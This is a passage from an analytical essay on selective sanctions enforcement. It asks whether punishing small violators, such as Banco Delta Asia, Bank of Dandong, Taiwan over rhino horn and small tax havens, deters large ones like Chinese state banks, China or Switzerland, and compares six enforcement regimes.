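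Other banks were frightened. Levey cited press reports that some two dozen financial institutions had cut back or ended their business with North Korea. An article in The Wall Street Journal said that China had followed Washington in moving against North Korean accounts, and that even Vietnam and Mongolia were reported to be cooperating. The best evidence about a large bank comes from the spring of 2007, when the Bank of China refused to handle the return of the $25 million, even though American and Chinese officials wanted it to. The money eventually went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a Russian bank.

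So the large banks were still scared, at least of that money. But the Treasury had just finalised its rule against Banco Delta Asia, which gave any bank that accepted a transfer from it a legal worry of its own. Treasury officials had also visited China, Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam to urge banks to drop North Korean customers, warning that it was almost impossible to tell their honest business from the rest. Bankers who had met these officials did not need to infer from a small bank's troubles that their own bank might be at risk.

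The retreat didn't last everywhere. The sanctions blog One Free Korea, in *Chinese banks are cracking down on N. Korean money laundering again*, credits the Bush administration's worldwide campaign with putting North Korea under severe financial strain until the administration lifted the pressure. In May 2013 the Bank of China closed the account of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, which the United States had sanctioned two months earlier. According to a news report excerpted in Hot Air's *China backs U.S. sanctions, reduces banking lifeline to North Korea* (2013), the closure would probably have little effect unless all Chinese banks did the same, because small regional banks could also handle foreign currency.

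### Kunlun and Dandong

Bank of Kunlun began as a city bank in Karamay, an oil town in far western China. The state oil company China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) took it over in 2009. On 31 July 2012 the US Treasury barred it from holding correspondent accounts in the United States because it had moved hundreds of millions of dollars for US-sanctioned Iranian banks. It was tiny compared with China's big state banks and had little American business to lose.

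Losing that access made Kunlun more useful for trade with Iran. Beijing routed Iranian transactions through it to shield the big banks, according to Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* (2026). China's imports of Iranian crude fell by about a fifth in 2012, partly because of a contract dispute and a European ban on insuring the cargoes. By 2014 imports were back to about their 2011 level, and China was still paying for the oil while its large banks avoided penalties.

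Kunlun could still lose only its owner's business abroad. In late 2018, when the United States restored the sanctions it had lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Kunlun told customers it would restrict Iranian payments. A bank that has little to lose from further sanctions may therefore still be cautious to protect its parent company.

Bank of Dandong, on the North Korean border, was the next example. On 29 June 2017 the Treasury proposed to cut it off under Section 311, and it made the rule final that November. Dandong had roughly $10 billion in assets, compared with about $3.5 trillion at ICBC. *Commence Primary Ignition* (2017), a post on One Free Korea, a blog that favored tougher sanctions, agreed with the choice of Dandong as the bank to make an example of. It described the Bank of China as the most flagrant violator but argued that a large bank called for a different strategy.

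In September 2017 China's central bank told Chinese banks to stop taking on North Korean business. The US action against the Bank of Dandong may have contributed, but its effect is impossible to separate from that of other events that summer. North Korea tested long-range missiles and a powerful nuclear bomb, China voted for two new rounds of United Nations sanctions, and President Trump signed an order threatening any foreign bank that knowingly handled significant trade with North Korea. Trade between China and North Korea then collapsed, mainly because the UN had banned most of what North Korea sold. Some of the finance continued in secret, and UN investigators kept finding representatives of North Korean banks working in China.

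A few weeks before the Dandong decision, the former Treasury official Juan Zarate told a Senate committee that the Chinese government's calculations would not change unless its own interests were "fundamentally threatened or affected" (Zarate 2017). The loss of one border bank's dollar accounts gave the government little reason to feel threatened.

### The teapots

China's independent refineries, known as teapots, are mostly in Shandong province and buy most of Iran's oil. The big state oil companies had largely stopped buying it openly years before the United States began to sanction teapots, so those sanctions can't be why they stopped. Chinese customs data show no official shipments for several years. The trade had moved to private firms. Bloomberg's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) explains that these firms typically depend less on American finance.

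The United States listed four teapots in 2025: Shandong Shouguang Luqing in March, Shandong Shengxing in April, Hebei Xinhai in May and Shandong Jincheng in October. The October round also included an oil terminal at Rizhao that was half owned by a subsidiary of Sinopec, one of the state oil giants. Sinopec itself was not listed. China still imported about 1.4 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2025, according to Gornall (2026), in *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?*

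On 24 April 2026 the Treasury sanctioned a much bigger refinery, Hengli Petrochemical's at Dalian. In *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran's Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet* (2026), the Treasury called Hengli China's second-largest teapot and said it had bought billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Hengli denies trading with Iran. Its complex is much larger than the word "teapot" suggests. It can process 20 million tonnes a year, according to Asia Times, or about 400,000 barrels a day.

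The Treasury threatened the refineries' banks at the same time. On 15 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that two Chinese banks, which he would not name, had received letters warning them of secondary sanctions if Iranian money passed through their accounts. On 28 April OFAC published an alert, *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026), telling banks to check any business with Chinese teapots, including teapots that OFAC had not yet sanctioned.

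China responded publicly on 2 May, when its commerce ministry forbade Chinese companies and individuals to comply with the sanctions on the five refineries. It had never used the 2021 rules that allow such an order. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the order also covers foreigners in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms. The consultancy Trivium China thought that the sanctions on Hengli finally prompted the order, because targeting so large a refinery could disrupt the whole petrochemical supply chain (*China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions*, 2026).

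A few days earlier, the financial regulator had privately advised the largest banks to pause new loans to the same five refineries and told them not to call in existing ones, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg also found that all four of the biggest state banks had lent to Hengli as recently as 2018. Hengli's parent company had expected to arrange 235 billion yuan (about $34 billion) of bank credit in 2026.

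This is the clearest case of large companies changing their conduct after the United States punished a smaller one, with two qualifications. Sanctioning Hengli risked far more than sanctioning the earlier teapots, and these banks knew Hengli as a customer. The pause also came within about two weeks of a letter, a listing and an alert that all warned banks they could be next.

The refineries themselves were harder to deter. *China's Teapot Refiners Rush To Secure Iranian Crude As Oil Prices Tumble* (Scott, 2026) reported that independent refiners were hurrying to buy Iranian crude in early July after prices fell. In August The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, still described Hengli as the main importer of Iranian crude. Once sanctioned, a refinery that had no American assets and paid in yuan had much less reason to stop.

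### Operation Economic Outcast

On 24 August 2026 Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to cut Iran off from its remaining trading partners. The United States was at war with Iran, and a deal to end the fighting had broken down in July. The Treasury penalised nearly 60 entities linked to Iran. Tang and Amiri (2026) report in *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* that several were in mainland China or Hong Kong, including a shipping business and the Chinese owner of a tanker, but none was a large Chinese bank.

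President Xi Jinping was due in Washington the following month, and Trump wanted to preserve a trade truce. Edgard Kagan, a former American ambassador, thought the announcement had carefully avoided specifics about China that might disrupt the visit. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, said Beijing was betting that the United States would be reluctant to hit major Chinese firms before the summit. Beijing warned that it would retaliate if the United States greatly expanded the sanctions to include Chinese companies, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington's Iran sanctions* (2026).

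The summit went ahead in September, and the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The sanctions continued. In October the Treasury listed 10 more entities and 16 individuals, including banks and oil middlemen linked to Iran (IranOilGas Network, *U.S. targets Iran-linked banks and oil networks*). On 23 November it listed about two dozen Iranian exchange houses and front companies, some in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Hong Kong (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). The Treasury again warned that anyone who helped Iran launder money could lose access to the American financial system. No report of these rounds mentions a big Chinese state bank or a parent state oil company among the targets, although Kunlun, CNPC's bank, remains under older sanctions.

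By September, the flow of Iranian oil to China had fallen to about a third of its 2025 level, or somewhat under half a million barrels a day. Teapots agreed to buy up to 20 million barrels from Iraq and Qatar for October and November. The timing alone might suggest that Economic Outcast had worked.

The American naval blockade is a better explanation for the fall in trade. The United States had reimposed it on Iranian ports and shipping on 13 July, six weeks before Bessent's announcement. By 21 August sellers were offering Chinese buyers less Iranian crude and prices had jumped (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*). If fear of sanctions had driven buyers away, sellers should have had to cut prices to find new ones. Fewer offers at higher prices suggest that the oil wasn't getting out. Fear of more sanctions may have contributed later, but the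 fall in trade is poor evidence that it did.

### Two small banks in China, two in Lithuania

Several big Chinese banks pulled back from Russian business when the United States had only threatened to punish banks for it. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order threatening foreign banks that handled significant business for Russia's war industries. Early in 2024 the big Chinese banks began to refuse or delay payments from Russia, although the United States had not yet cut off any Chinese bank under the order. Some of the business moved to small banks near the Russian border.

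In July 2025 the European Union banned European firms from dealing with two small Chinese banks, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank. China's large banks had already become cautious, so the ban could do little more to deter them. On 13 August China responded by forbidding its own citizens and organisations to deal with two small Lithuanian banks, Urbo Bankas and Mano Bankas, which had little or no Chinese business.

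Each side had found a target it could punish with almost no harm to itself. Deutsche Bank or BNP Paribas could learn very little from the Lithuanian case about whether China would give up their services. The Chinese response also did not keep the EU from choosing bigger targets. In October 2025 the EU sanctioned two Chinese refineries and a Hong Kong trading company. The trading company and one of the refineries belonged to the state oil group that controls PetroChina.

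### India pays and China doesn't

The United States chose a target it had more to lose by punishing. On 6 August 2025, Trump ordered an additional 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. When it took effect on 27 August, the total rate on many Indian exports reached 50%. The United States had imported about $87 billion of goods from India in 2024, and successive presidents had courted India as a partner against China. The tariff therefore meant higher prices for American importers and worse relations with India.

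China bought even more Russian oil than India but faced no such penalty. On 11 August, five days after the order on India, Trump extended the trade truce with China for 90 days. The United States had imported about $439 billion of goods from China in 2024, five times as much as from India, and earlier in 2025 China had shown it could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason, saying that if the United States penalised China for refining Russian oil, buyers around the world would pay more for it.

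By the two-firm calculation, observers should have learned more about American resolve from the tariff on India than from a dozen listings of border banks. But China saw Washington decide in the same month to leave it alone over the same offence, so it did not need to infer its own treatment from India's.

Chinese state companies did react two months later, when the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers. Within days, the Chinese companies had reportedly suspended purchases of seaborne Russian crude. If they kept buying from the two producers, they directly risked secondary sanctions, a danger the tariff on India had not created for them. Trump removed the additional tariff on India in February 2026 as part of a trade deal in which, according to Washington, India promised to stop buying Russian oil.

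### What are the large banks afraid of?

A large bank may avoid Iranian business even if it thinks the United States is very unlikely to dare to cut it off. As in the example of the two firms, it should stop a forbidden trade once the expected loss from punishment exceeds the profit. The table shows that point for three imaginary firms.

| Firm | Profit from the trade | Loss if punished | Chance of punishment at which it should stop |
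|---|---|---|---|
| Large state bank | $50 million | $20 billion | 0.25% |
| Large private refiner | $300 million | $1 billion | 30% |
| Border bank with almost no dollar business | $5 million | $1 million | Never |

The state bank should stop even if it thinks its chance of being punished by the United States is only 1 in 400, while the border bank should carry on even if it is certain to be punished. This matches what happened over North Korea, Iran and Russia. The large banks withdrew although the United States had never cut one of them off, and small firms took over the trade even as the United States kept punishing firms like them.

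A rise from 20% to 21%, as in the earlier example, would not change what any of the three does. The state bank would already have stopped at 20%, and the refiner would still be trading at 21%. For big banks, 20% is usually well past the point at which they should stop.

Banks may have learned from Banco Delta Asia how much they could lose under Section 311. Few bankers had seen what the measure could do before 2005, and it was startling that a mere proposal to use it could set off a run and lead others to shun a bank within months. Bankers could learn this from a small bank as well as from a large one, but they couldn't learn from a small bank whether Washington would accept the consequences of ruining the Bank of China.

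Chinese banks had better evidence of how American authorities treat large banks than any Macau bank's case could provide. In 2014 BNP Paribas, the biggest bank in France, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. American authorities were evidently willing to punish a very large bank in an allied country. They fined it and briefly restricted some of its dollar business, but did not expel it from the dollar system. A Chinese bank could reasonably fear a heavy fine while doubting that it would ever be cut off.

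Beijing's behaviour suggests that it has such doubts. It ordered Chinese firms to defy the sanctions on Hengli, which it would hardly have done if it expected the United States to cut off ICBC, since ICBC and its peers would then have to break either Chinese or American law. Eurasia Group analysts quoted by Bloomberg expected stronger countermeasures if Washington extended secondary sanctions to the refineries' banks or to major state companies. Yet the regulator's advice to pause new loans shows that Chinese officials saw some risk of such sanctions.

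None of these cases separates the effect of an example from that of a direct threat, because the United States nearly always used both. Treasury officials toured Asia after naming Banco Delta Asia, Trump's order followed the Dandong decision, and Bessent's letters went out just before the Hengli listing. The Russian case of 2024 comes closest, because large banks pulled back after a threat and before any Chinese bank had been punished under it. That threat may have frightened them only because of Banco Delta Asia, Dandong and BNP Paribas, in which case small examples help keep later threats believable. But the banks feared for their own dollar accounts, and a firm or government that could do without such accounts would have no closely equivalent fear.

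## What happened in other regimes that punished small violators and spared large ones?

Few enforcers can make a threat as frightening as the loss of dollar accounts. Others threaten to close an export market, stop a loan or refuse to sell weapons, and they too have often been lenient with violators when punishing them would have hurt the enforcer's own interests. For six such regimes, there are records of how both the punished and the spared violators later behaved.

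### Rhino horn and tiger bone

In the early 1990s, both Taiwan and China had large markets for rhino horn and tiger bone, which some traditional medicines contain. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, forbids commercial trade in either. An American law called the Pelly Amendment lets a cabinet secretary certify that a country is undermining such a treaty, and the president may then ban imports from that country. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt certified both Taiwan and China in September 1993. In April 1994, President Clinton banned wildlife imports from Taiwan but not from China.

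Clinton (1994), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Rhinoceros and Tiger Trade*, explained why the United States treated China and Taiwan differently. China had collected much of its stock of horn and bone, burned some in public and prosecuted many traders, though it stayed certified because Clinton thought its progress was insufficient. Taiwan's voluntary register had located only a third of the stocks that owners had declared in 1990, and its legislature had not yet passed a stronger wildlife law.

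Crawford (1995), in *Conflicts Between the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*, reports less flattering explanations for why Clinton punished Taiwan and spared China. His decision on China's trading privileges was less than two months away, and he may not have wanted another quarrel with Beijing. By then, cabinet secretaries had issued thirty-one certifications under the law without any president imposing a ban, so critics called it a paper tiger. When a reporter asked an American environmental official why Taiwan was on the list and China wasn't, the official answered, "1.08 billion people". Yet Crawford thinks China may have done more than Taiwan, since an authoritarian government could pass laws and run undercover operations faster than a new democracy could.

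The ban cost the United States little. Animal People's *Saving marine mammals and tigers* valued the banned trade at $20 million a year, mostly reptile-skin shoes and coral trinkets, out of $23.5 billion in Taiwanese exports to America. It called the sanctions "more a message than a lever". Babbitt later said similarly in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Taiwan Helps Protect Endangered Species; Interior Secretary Removes Certification* (1996) that Clinton had wanted to show the "global community" that America took conservation seriously.

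Taiwan did set heavier penalties, train its police and open a forensic laboratory, and rhino and tiger products largely disappeared from its shops. Clinton lifted the ban in June 1995, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Termination of the Pelly Amendment Certification of Taiwan* (1997). The loss of $20 million in sales can hardly explain all of these changes. Taiwan also had to consider its reputation abroad, and Clinton had noted in his letter that he had the power to ban more imports.

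China outlawed trade in rhino horn and tiger bone in May 1993, almost a year before the ban on Taiwan, so Taiwan's punishment cannot have caused the Chinese law. The threat to China itself may have contributed. South Korea, another main market, joined CITES in July 1993, also before Clinton punished anyone.

The Chinese ban formally remained in place, but illegal sales continued. A few tiger farmers kept breeding animals, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's conservation image tarnished* recounts that they lobbied for the trade to reopen. In October 2018 the government announced that hospitals could use rhino horn and tiger bone from farmed animals. Two weeks later it postponed the change, a decision that Caixin Global's *China Shelves Rule Allowing Trade in Tiger, Rhino Parts* (2018) called a rare concession to environmental advocates at home and abroad. The postponement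 may have been incomplete, since the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chinese Government document signals decision to open tiger trade* (2019) describes a provincial document from March 2019 that still offered permits in special circumstances.

Other countries had reason to watch the Taiwanese case because it was the first time a president had banned a country's goods under the law. As the example of the two firms suggests, a first punishment under a neglected rule can teach observers something even when the punisher gives up little to impose it. But American officials have certified Norway, Japan and Iceland over whaling without a president banning their goods, and all three went on whaling.

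### Fishing

The European Union imports more fish than anyone else, and it uses this buying power to press other states to control their fleets. According to the European Commission's *Illegal fishing*, the Commission first warns a state that tolerates illegal fishing with a "yellow card". If the state doesn't improve, it gets a red card, and EU countries must turn away fish caught by its vessels.

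Between 2012 and early 2022 the Commission opened 27 of these procedures, and six ended in a red card. Fourteen of the 27 countries exported little or no fish to the EU in the year before their warning. When Cameroon received a red card in January 2023, Cambodia, Comoros and St Vincent and the Grenadines were already under one (Africanews' *Cameroonian fishery products banned in EU commission*, 2023). Trinidad and Tobago received one later that year.

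China has the world's largest distant-water fleet and has never received even a yellow card from the EU. In October 2023 the European Parliament's *Implications of Chinese fishing operations for EU fisheries and the way forward* noted that China had scored worst of 152 coastal states on an index of illegal fishing in both 2019 and 2022. It called for zero tolerance to apply to every country "irrespective of size". China sold the EU fishery products worth €1.8 billion in 2022, so a ban would have removed a large amount of seafood from the European market.

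The Commission can partly answer this criticism. A state with no fish to sell to Europe can still rent its flag to foreign owners who want to avoid inspection, as Cameroon and Comoros did, and their catch can reach Europe through other ports. The procedure also judges whether a government cooperates, which is separate from how much illegal fish its vessels catch. China tightened its rules for distant waters in 2020, and the Commission told Parliament that it had taken steps on ships that operate only on the high seas (Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on China to take action*).

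But the treatment of other states also suggests that trade matters. Comoros went from a yellow card in 2015 to a red one in 2017. Vietnam, a major seafood exporter, received its yellow card in 2017, and nine years later it still had the warning but had not been banned. In October 2026 its deputy prime minister called removal of the card an especially important political task (Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority*, 2026). The difference in treatment may be partly deserved, because Vietnam has worked on vessel registration, satellite tracking and records of landings, whereas Comoros didn't know where its own fleet was.

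Warnings have changed some of the states that received them. Thailand, a big tuna exporter, rewrote its fisheries law, introduced criminal penalties and built a new control system after receiving a yellow card in 2015. Taiwan received a card the same year, and the Commission lifted it after three and a half years of cooperation. Panama and Ghana relaxed their efforts after the Commission withdrew their cards, and each received a second.

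It is harder to find states that reformed because of what happened to others. The Commission usually talks to a government privately before it issues a card, and most governments make the changes at that stage. Knowing that cards exist and that red ones sometimes follow probably helps persuade them. But the Commission has also just warned them that they may get a card themselves, so it is hard to tell how much the punishment of other states influenced them.

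China has done some of what Europe asked without being given a card. In 2025 it joined the main treaty on inspecting foreign fishing vessels in port, two years after the European Parliament complained that it had not joined. Chinese officials had already been discussing reforms for years, and no evidence links the decision to Cameroon's punishment. The United States still named China for illegal fishing in 2026, along with Russia and four smaller states. Naming a large state is easy because an initial finding only starts consultations. The expensive step comes later, if the United States closes its ports to the state's vessels or bans its fish.

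### Tax havens

In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began a campaign against what it called harmful tax competition. Luxembourg and Switzerland, two members with large banking industries built on secrecy, abstained from approving the report that launched the campaign.

In June 2000 the OECD published a list of 35 tax havens, nearly all of them small islands or microstates, and gave them about a year to promise reform or face penalties. It separately listed 47 possibly harmful tax arrangements in its member countries, with a later deadline and no comparable threat. According to *Effective Tax Blacklists* (2025), a blacklist works through sanctions and through stigma, which may drive investors away. At this stage the OECD was relying on stigma and had not yet imposed sanctions.

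The havens responded by demanding a "level playing field". They argued that if Barbados gave up secrecy and Switzerland kept it, the money would move to Zurich. Many promised to reform only if OECD members did the same. In 2001 the new American Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew support for much of the campaign. The OECD then cut its demands back to openness and the exchange of information, and agreed not to penalise havens before it penalised members that behaved the same way. In 2003 it conceded that there was no level playing field and began working with the havens to create one, and its members never imposed the collective penalties.

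Sharman's *Havens in a Storm*, based on interviews in twenty-two countries, treats the defeat of the OECD's campaign against tax havens as a victory of weak states over strong ones. In his account, the havens won the argument because the OECD's influence depended on its reputation as an impartial body of experts, and it looked neither impartial nor expert when it bullied small countries over practices it tolerated among its own members. The change of government in Washington is an obvious rival explanation, since the Bush administration had its own doubts about stopping countries from competing on tax. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, because the double standard gave American opponents of the campaign a respectable reason to end it.

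Switzerland and Luxembourg kept bank secrecy for most of another decade. They gave way in March 2009, after American prosecutors had pursued UBS, the largest Swiss bank, and the G20 group of major economies had threatened a new blacklist that could include them. UBS paid $780 million and handed over the names of some American customers. More than a hundred jurisdictions, including small havens, later agreed to exchange account information automatically. The United States is now the one large economy that has never joined this exchange. The G20 also took up harmful tax practices again in 2013, this time in a plan that covered its own members.

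### IMF loans

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in trouble on conditions such as reducing deficits and controlling inflation. It pays in instalments and can suspend the next one if a government breaks the conditions. In *Lending Credibility* (2002), the political scientist Randall Stone studied how long these suspensions lasted, following 26 post-communist countries month by month through the 1990s.

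Stone found that the Fund suspended loans even to countries that mattered to its powerful members, but for shorter periods. He measured importance mainly by how much American aid a country received. Important borrowers also broke their conditions more often, and had more inflation as a result. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), he used monthly data on 53 countries from 1990 to 2000 and again found weaker enforcement for governments with rich patrons. In addition to American aid, he measured patronage by votes at the United Nations and membership of postcolonial organisations.

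The expected length of a suspension can determine whether a government breaks the IMF's conditions. Suppose a government would gain 30 by overspending before an election, and each month without IMF money costs it 5. If it expects a nine-month suspension, it would lose 45 by overspending, so it keeps to the conditions. If the IMF favours it and it expects only a three-month suspension, it would lose 15, so it overspends. The IMF would then suspend the favoured government at every election and never suspend the unfavoured one, so a count of suspensions would wrongly suggest that the IMF was stricter with the governments it favours.

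Russia was the most important borrower in Stone's first study. The Fund approved a loan of about $10 billion in March 1996, three months before a presidential election that Western governments badly wanted Boris Yeltsin to win. It delayed payments several times over poor tax collection but soon resumed them each time. In July 1998 it led another rescue and paid out $4.8 billion, but Russia defaulted in August. Bulgaria lacked this kind of Western support, and when it failed to meet the terms of its programme in 1996, the Fund withheld the money through a banking collapse and near-hyperinflation, until a new government accepted a strict currency regime in 1997.

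American aid might go to governments with unusual difficulties that would lead them to break conditions whatever the Fund did. Stone's monthly data help address this possibility but can't rule it out. His explanation also doesn't require governments to learn from each other's punishments, because each one looks at its own standing in Washington. A Russian finance minister who saw Bulgaria suffer would have had little reason to expect the same for Russia.

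### Budget rules

Members of the EU have agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of national income. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a euro member that exceeds that limit can face recommendations and deadlines, and finally a fine. Germany insisted on the pact, mainly because it distrusted southern Europe.

Ireland was the first country to receive a formal reprimand, in February 2001, because the other members thought its budget would overheat the economy. It was running a large surplus. Portugal came next, in 2002, after its deficit for the previous year turned out to be above 4%. It raised value-added tax, sold assets and brought the deficit back under 3%, at least temporarily.

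By 2003 both France and Germany were over the EU's deficit limit and expected to stay there. The Commission proposed moving both to the last stage before fines. On 25 November 2003 the finance ministers refused and put the procedures on hold, though Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected. The European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision in July 2004 but held that they did not have to adopt the Commission's proposals. In February 2005 the ministers moved Greece to the last stage before fines, the step they had refused to take against France and Germany. That year the governments also rewrote the Stability and Growth Pact to allow more excuses and longer deadlines.

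Greece had a larger deficit and had reported false figures, so the comparison with it is imperfect. Spain and Hungary are a closer pair. In March 2012, euro ministers let Spain aim for a deficit of 5.3% of GDP instead of 4.4%, and the next day EU ministers suspended €495 million of development funds for Hungary. The two cases still differed, because Hungary had been under the EU's excessive deficit procedure since it joined in 2004, while Spain had a new government and a banking crisis. Hungary produced new measures, and the ministers released the money in June before Hungary had lost any.

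After escaping punishment in 2003, France and Germany both brought their deficits back under 3% of GDP by 2006, helped by better growth. Germany later wrote a strict debt limit into its constitution, while France exceeded 3% again in 2008 and stayed above it for nine years. When a French broadcaster asked Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker in 2016 why France kept getting more time, he said it was "because it is France". Two months later the EU set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero, so by then a smaller member, Portugal, was also being treated leniently.

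Enforcement has been more even recently. The EU suspended its deficit rules during the pandemic and revised them in 2024. That July it opened procedures against France and Italy as well as Belgium, Hungary, Malta, Poland and Slovakia, and in 2025 it opened one against Austria. In November 2025 the Commission assessed Finland and Germany and recommended a procedure only for Finland, because it found that defence spending explained all of Germany's excess. The ministers agreed in January 2026. No government had paid a fine for its deficit in the more than 25 years up to then.

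The EU barely punished anybody, so it's difficult to say that punishing small members failed to deter large ones. Small members also had some reason to obey even without the threat of punishment. In a small, open economy, much of any extra public spending goes on imports, so a government gains less by breaking the limit, and nervous investors can quickly raise its borrowing costs. These pressures may explain Portugal's cuts in 2002 as much as the pact does.

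### Russian weapons

Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) in 2017, partly to punish Russia for interfering in the 2016 election. Section 231 requires the president to penalise anyone who makes a significant purchase from the Russian arms industry. The United States treated three buyers of the same weapon, the S-400 air defence missile, in three different ways.

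In September 2018 the United States sanctioned the Chinese military's purchasing department and its director, Li Shangfu, for buying S-400 equipment and Su-35 fighters. China is not a weak violator, but the United States had little business to lose by sanctioning this agency because it had refused to sell weapons to China since 1989. China kept the fighters and the missiles, and in 2023 it made Li defence minister.

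Turkey, a NATO member, received its first S-400s in July 2019, ten months after the action against China. The United States promptly removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, but did not impose CAATSA sanctions until December 2020, when Congress was about to require them. It then stopped export licences for Turkey's defence procurement agency but did not sanction the wider Turkish economy. Turkey still had the missiles five years later.

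India signed a contract for more than $5 billion worth of S-400s on 5 October 2018, fifteen days after the sanctions on the Chinese agency. Deliveries began in late 2021, and the United States has not sanctioned India for them. Washington was courting India, but leniency was also defensible on the merits, because India was already buying more arms from America, France and Israel. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Russia's share of Indian arms imports fell from 72% in 2010–14 to 36% in 2020–24. India had many reasons of its own to buy less from Russia, including late deliveries and a wish to build weapons at home.

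Three smaller buyers, by contrast, did not complete their purchases of Russian aircraft. Indonesia agreed in February 2018 to buy eleven Su-35s for about $1.1 billion, but by the end of 2021 its air force chief said it had given them up. The Philippines dropped a $227 million order for sixteen transport helicopters in 2022, and its former defence secretary cited the risk of American sanctions. Egypt ordered Su-35s, received American warnings and never took delivery.

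This is probably the best evidence from any of the six regimes that a sanctions law deterred parties other than the one punished. However, Indonesia had trouble arranging payment, which was to be partly in palm oil and other commodities, and the Philippine cancellation came after Russia had invaded Ukraine. The timing also weakens the case for making examples of violators. In January 2018, before it had punished any buyer, the State Department said that foreign governments had already abandoned purchases worth several billion dollars because of the law.

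### Comparing the six

| Regime | Treated harshly | Treated leniently | What similar small parties did | What the favoured party did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Taiwan | China | South Korea had already joined the treaty | Kept its 1993 ban, with illegal sales continuing |
| Fishing | Comoros, Cambodia, Cameroon and others | China | Many reformed after warnings of their own | Tightened some rules without a card |
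| Tax | 35 small havens | Switzerland, Luxembourg | Many promised reform if OECD members did the same | Kept bank secrecy until 2009 |
| Loans | Borrowers without patrons | Russia and other important borrowers | Broke conditions less often | Broke them more often |
| Budgets | Greece, Hungary | France, Germany, Spain | Mixed | Germany recovered, France repeatedly exceeded the limit |
| Arms | A Chinese agency, Turkey | India | Indonesia, the Philippines and Egypt dropped orders | Took the missiles |

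Small parties that faced punishment often gave way, as Taiwan, Thailand and Hungary did. There is weaker evidence that seeing this led similar parties to give way, because the enforcer had usually threatened them too. There is no evidence from the six regimes that a large party changed course because a small one had been punished. When large parties did change, there was a more direct cause, such as the prosecution of UBS or the protests over tiger bone. This agrees with the studies of reputation, in which observers give most weight to cases like their own.

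The six regimes are a small sample and not a random one, since people write about selective enforcement mainly when someone has objected to it. If a large state had quietly decided in 1995 to obey a rule because of what happened to Taiwan, the table would not show it.

### What exemptions do to a rule

Fear is only one reason to obey a rule. A government may also obey because it thinks the rule is fair, or because it expects others to obey and doesn't want to be the one to break the arrangement. The lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that international rules, which police seldom enforce, depend heavily on such reasons. He thought a rule's legitimacy comes partly from coherence, meaning that the rule treats like cases alike. Exceptions do little harm if they follow from a principle that applies to everyone.

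Visibly exempting a powerful violator weakens the pressure on small states to comply in two ways. It suggests that the enforcer cares about something other than the rule, so a small state that gets punished can tell its voters that it is a victim. It also makes compliance less worthwhile, because a tax haven that gives up secrecy while Switzerland keeps it loses its customers without stopping the tax evasion.

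The tax campaign shows both effects. The complaint had consequences there because the havens wrote their demand for equal treatment into their promises. In the other regimes, the evidence mostly shows that people complained. Members of the European Parliament want the Commission to issue fishing cards "without regard to a country's size or economic and commercial influence", but Thailand and Taiwan reformed even though China had no card. Four governments protested when France and Germany were spared in 2003, and the pact became looser two years later, partly because economists had long thought the old version too rigid.

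By Franck's standard, the reason for an exemption matters as well as its size. If China had done more than Taiwan about rhino horn by 1994, it was coherent to spare China. But outsiders couldn't easily check whether it had, and the remark about 1.08 billion people gave them a simpler explanation. The EU's allowance for defence spending is easier to justify because any member can apply for it, even if it happened to suit Germany better than Finland.

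Supporters of partial enforcement reply that a rule can do some good even if it isn't enforced against everyone. The EU IUU Fishing Coalition (2022), a group of campaigning organisations, reported that the card system had reduced illegal fishing and improved laws in several of the countries that received cards. The coalition favours the system and so isn't neutral, but the Thai reforms were real, and the lack of a warning to China didn't make fish in Thai waters worse off.

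How much good partial enforcement does depends on where the violations go. Let s be the share of all violations that come from parties the enforcer is willing to punish, d the fraction of those violations that they give up, and m the fraction of the abandoned business that moves to parties the enforcer won't touch. Total violations then fall by:

s × d × (1 − m)

If small states commit 40% of the violations and give up half of them, and a quarter of that business moves elsewhere, the total falls by 15%. If resentment at the exemption means that they give up only a quarter, it falls by 7.5%. If all the business moves, it doesn't fall at all. (These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured m for any of the six regimes.)

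Punishing small violators probably moved little of the wildlife trade elsewhere, because a Taiwanese patient who can't find rhino horn at the local pharmacy won't usually fly to Guangzhou for it. Tax havens had good reason to fear that nearly all their business would move, since a depositor can transfer an account in an afternoon. Fishing falls somewhere in between, because a trawler can't easily move to unfamiliar waters, but after a red card its owner can register it under another flag and keep selling the catch to Europe.

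## When does making an example of the weak backfire?

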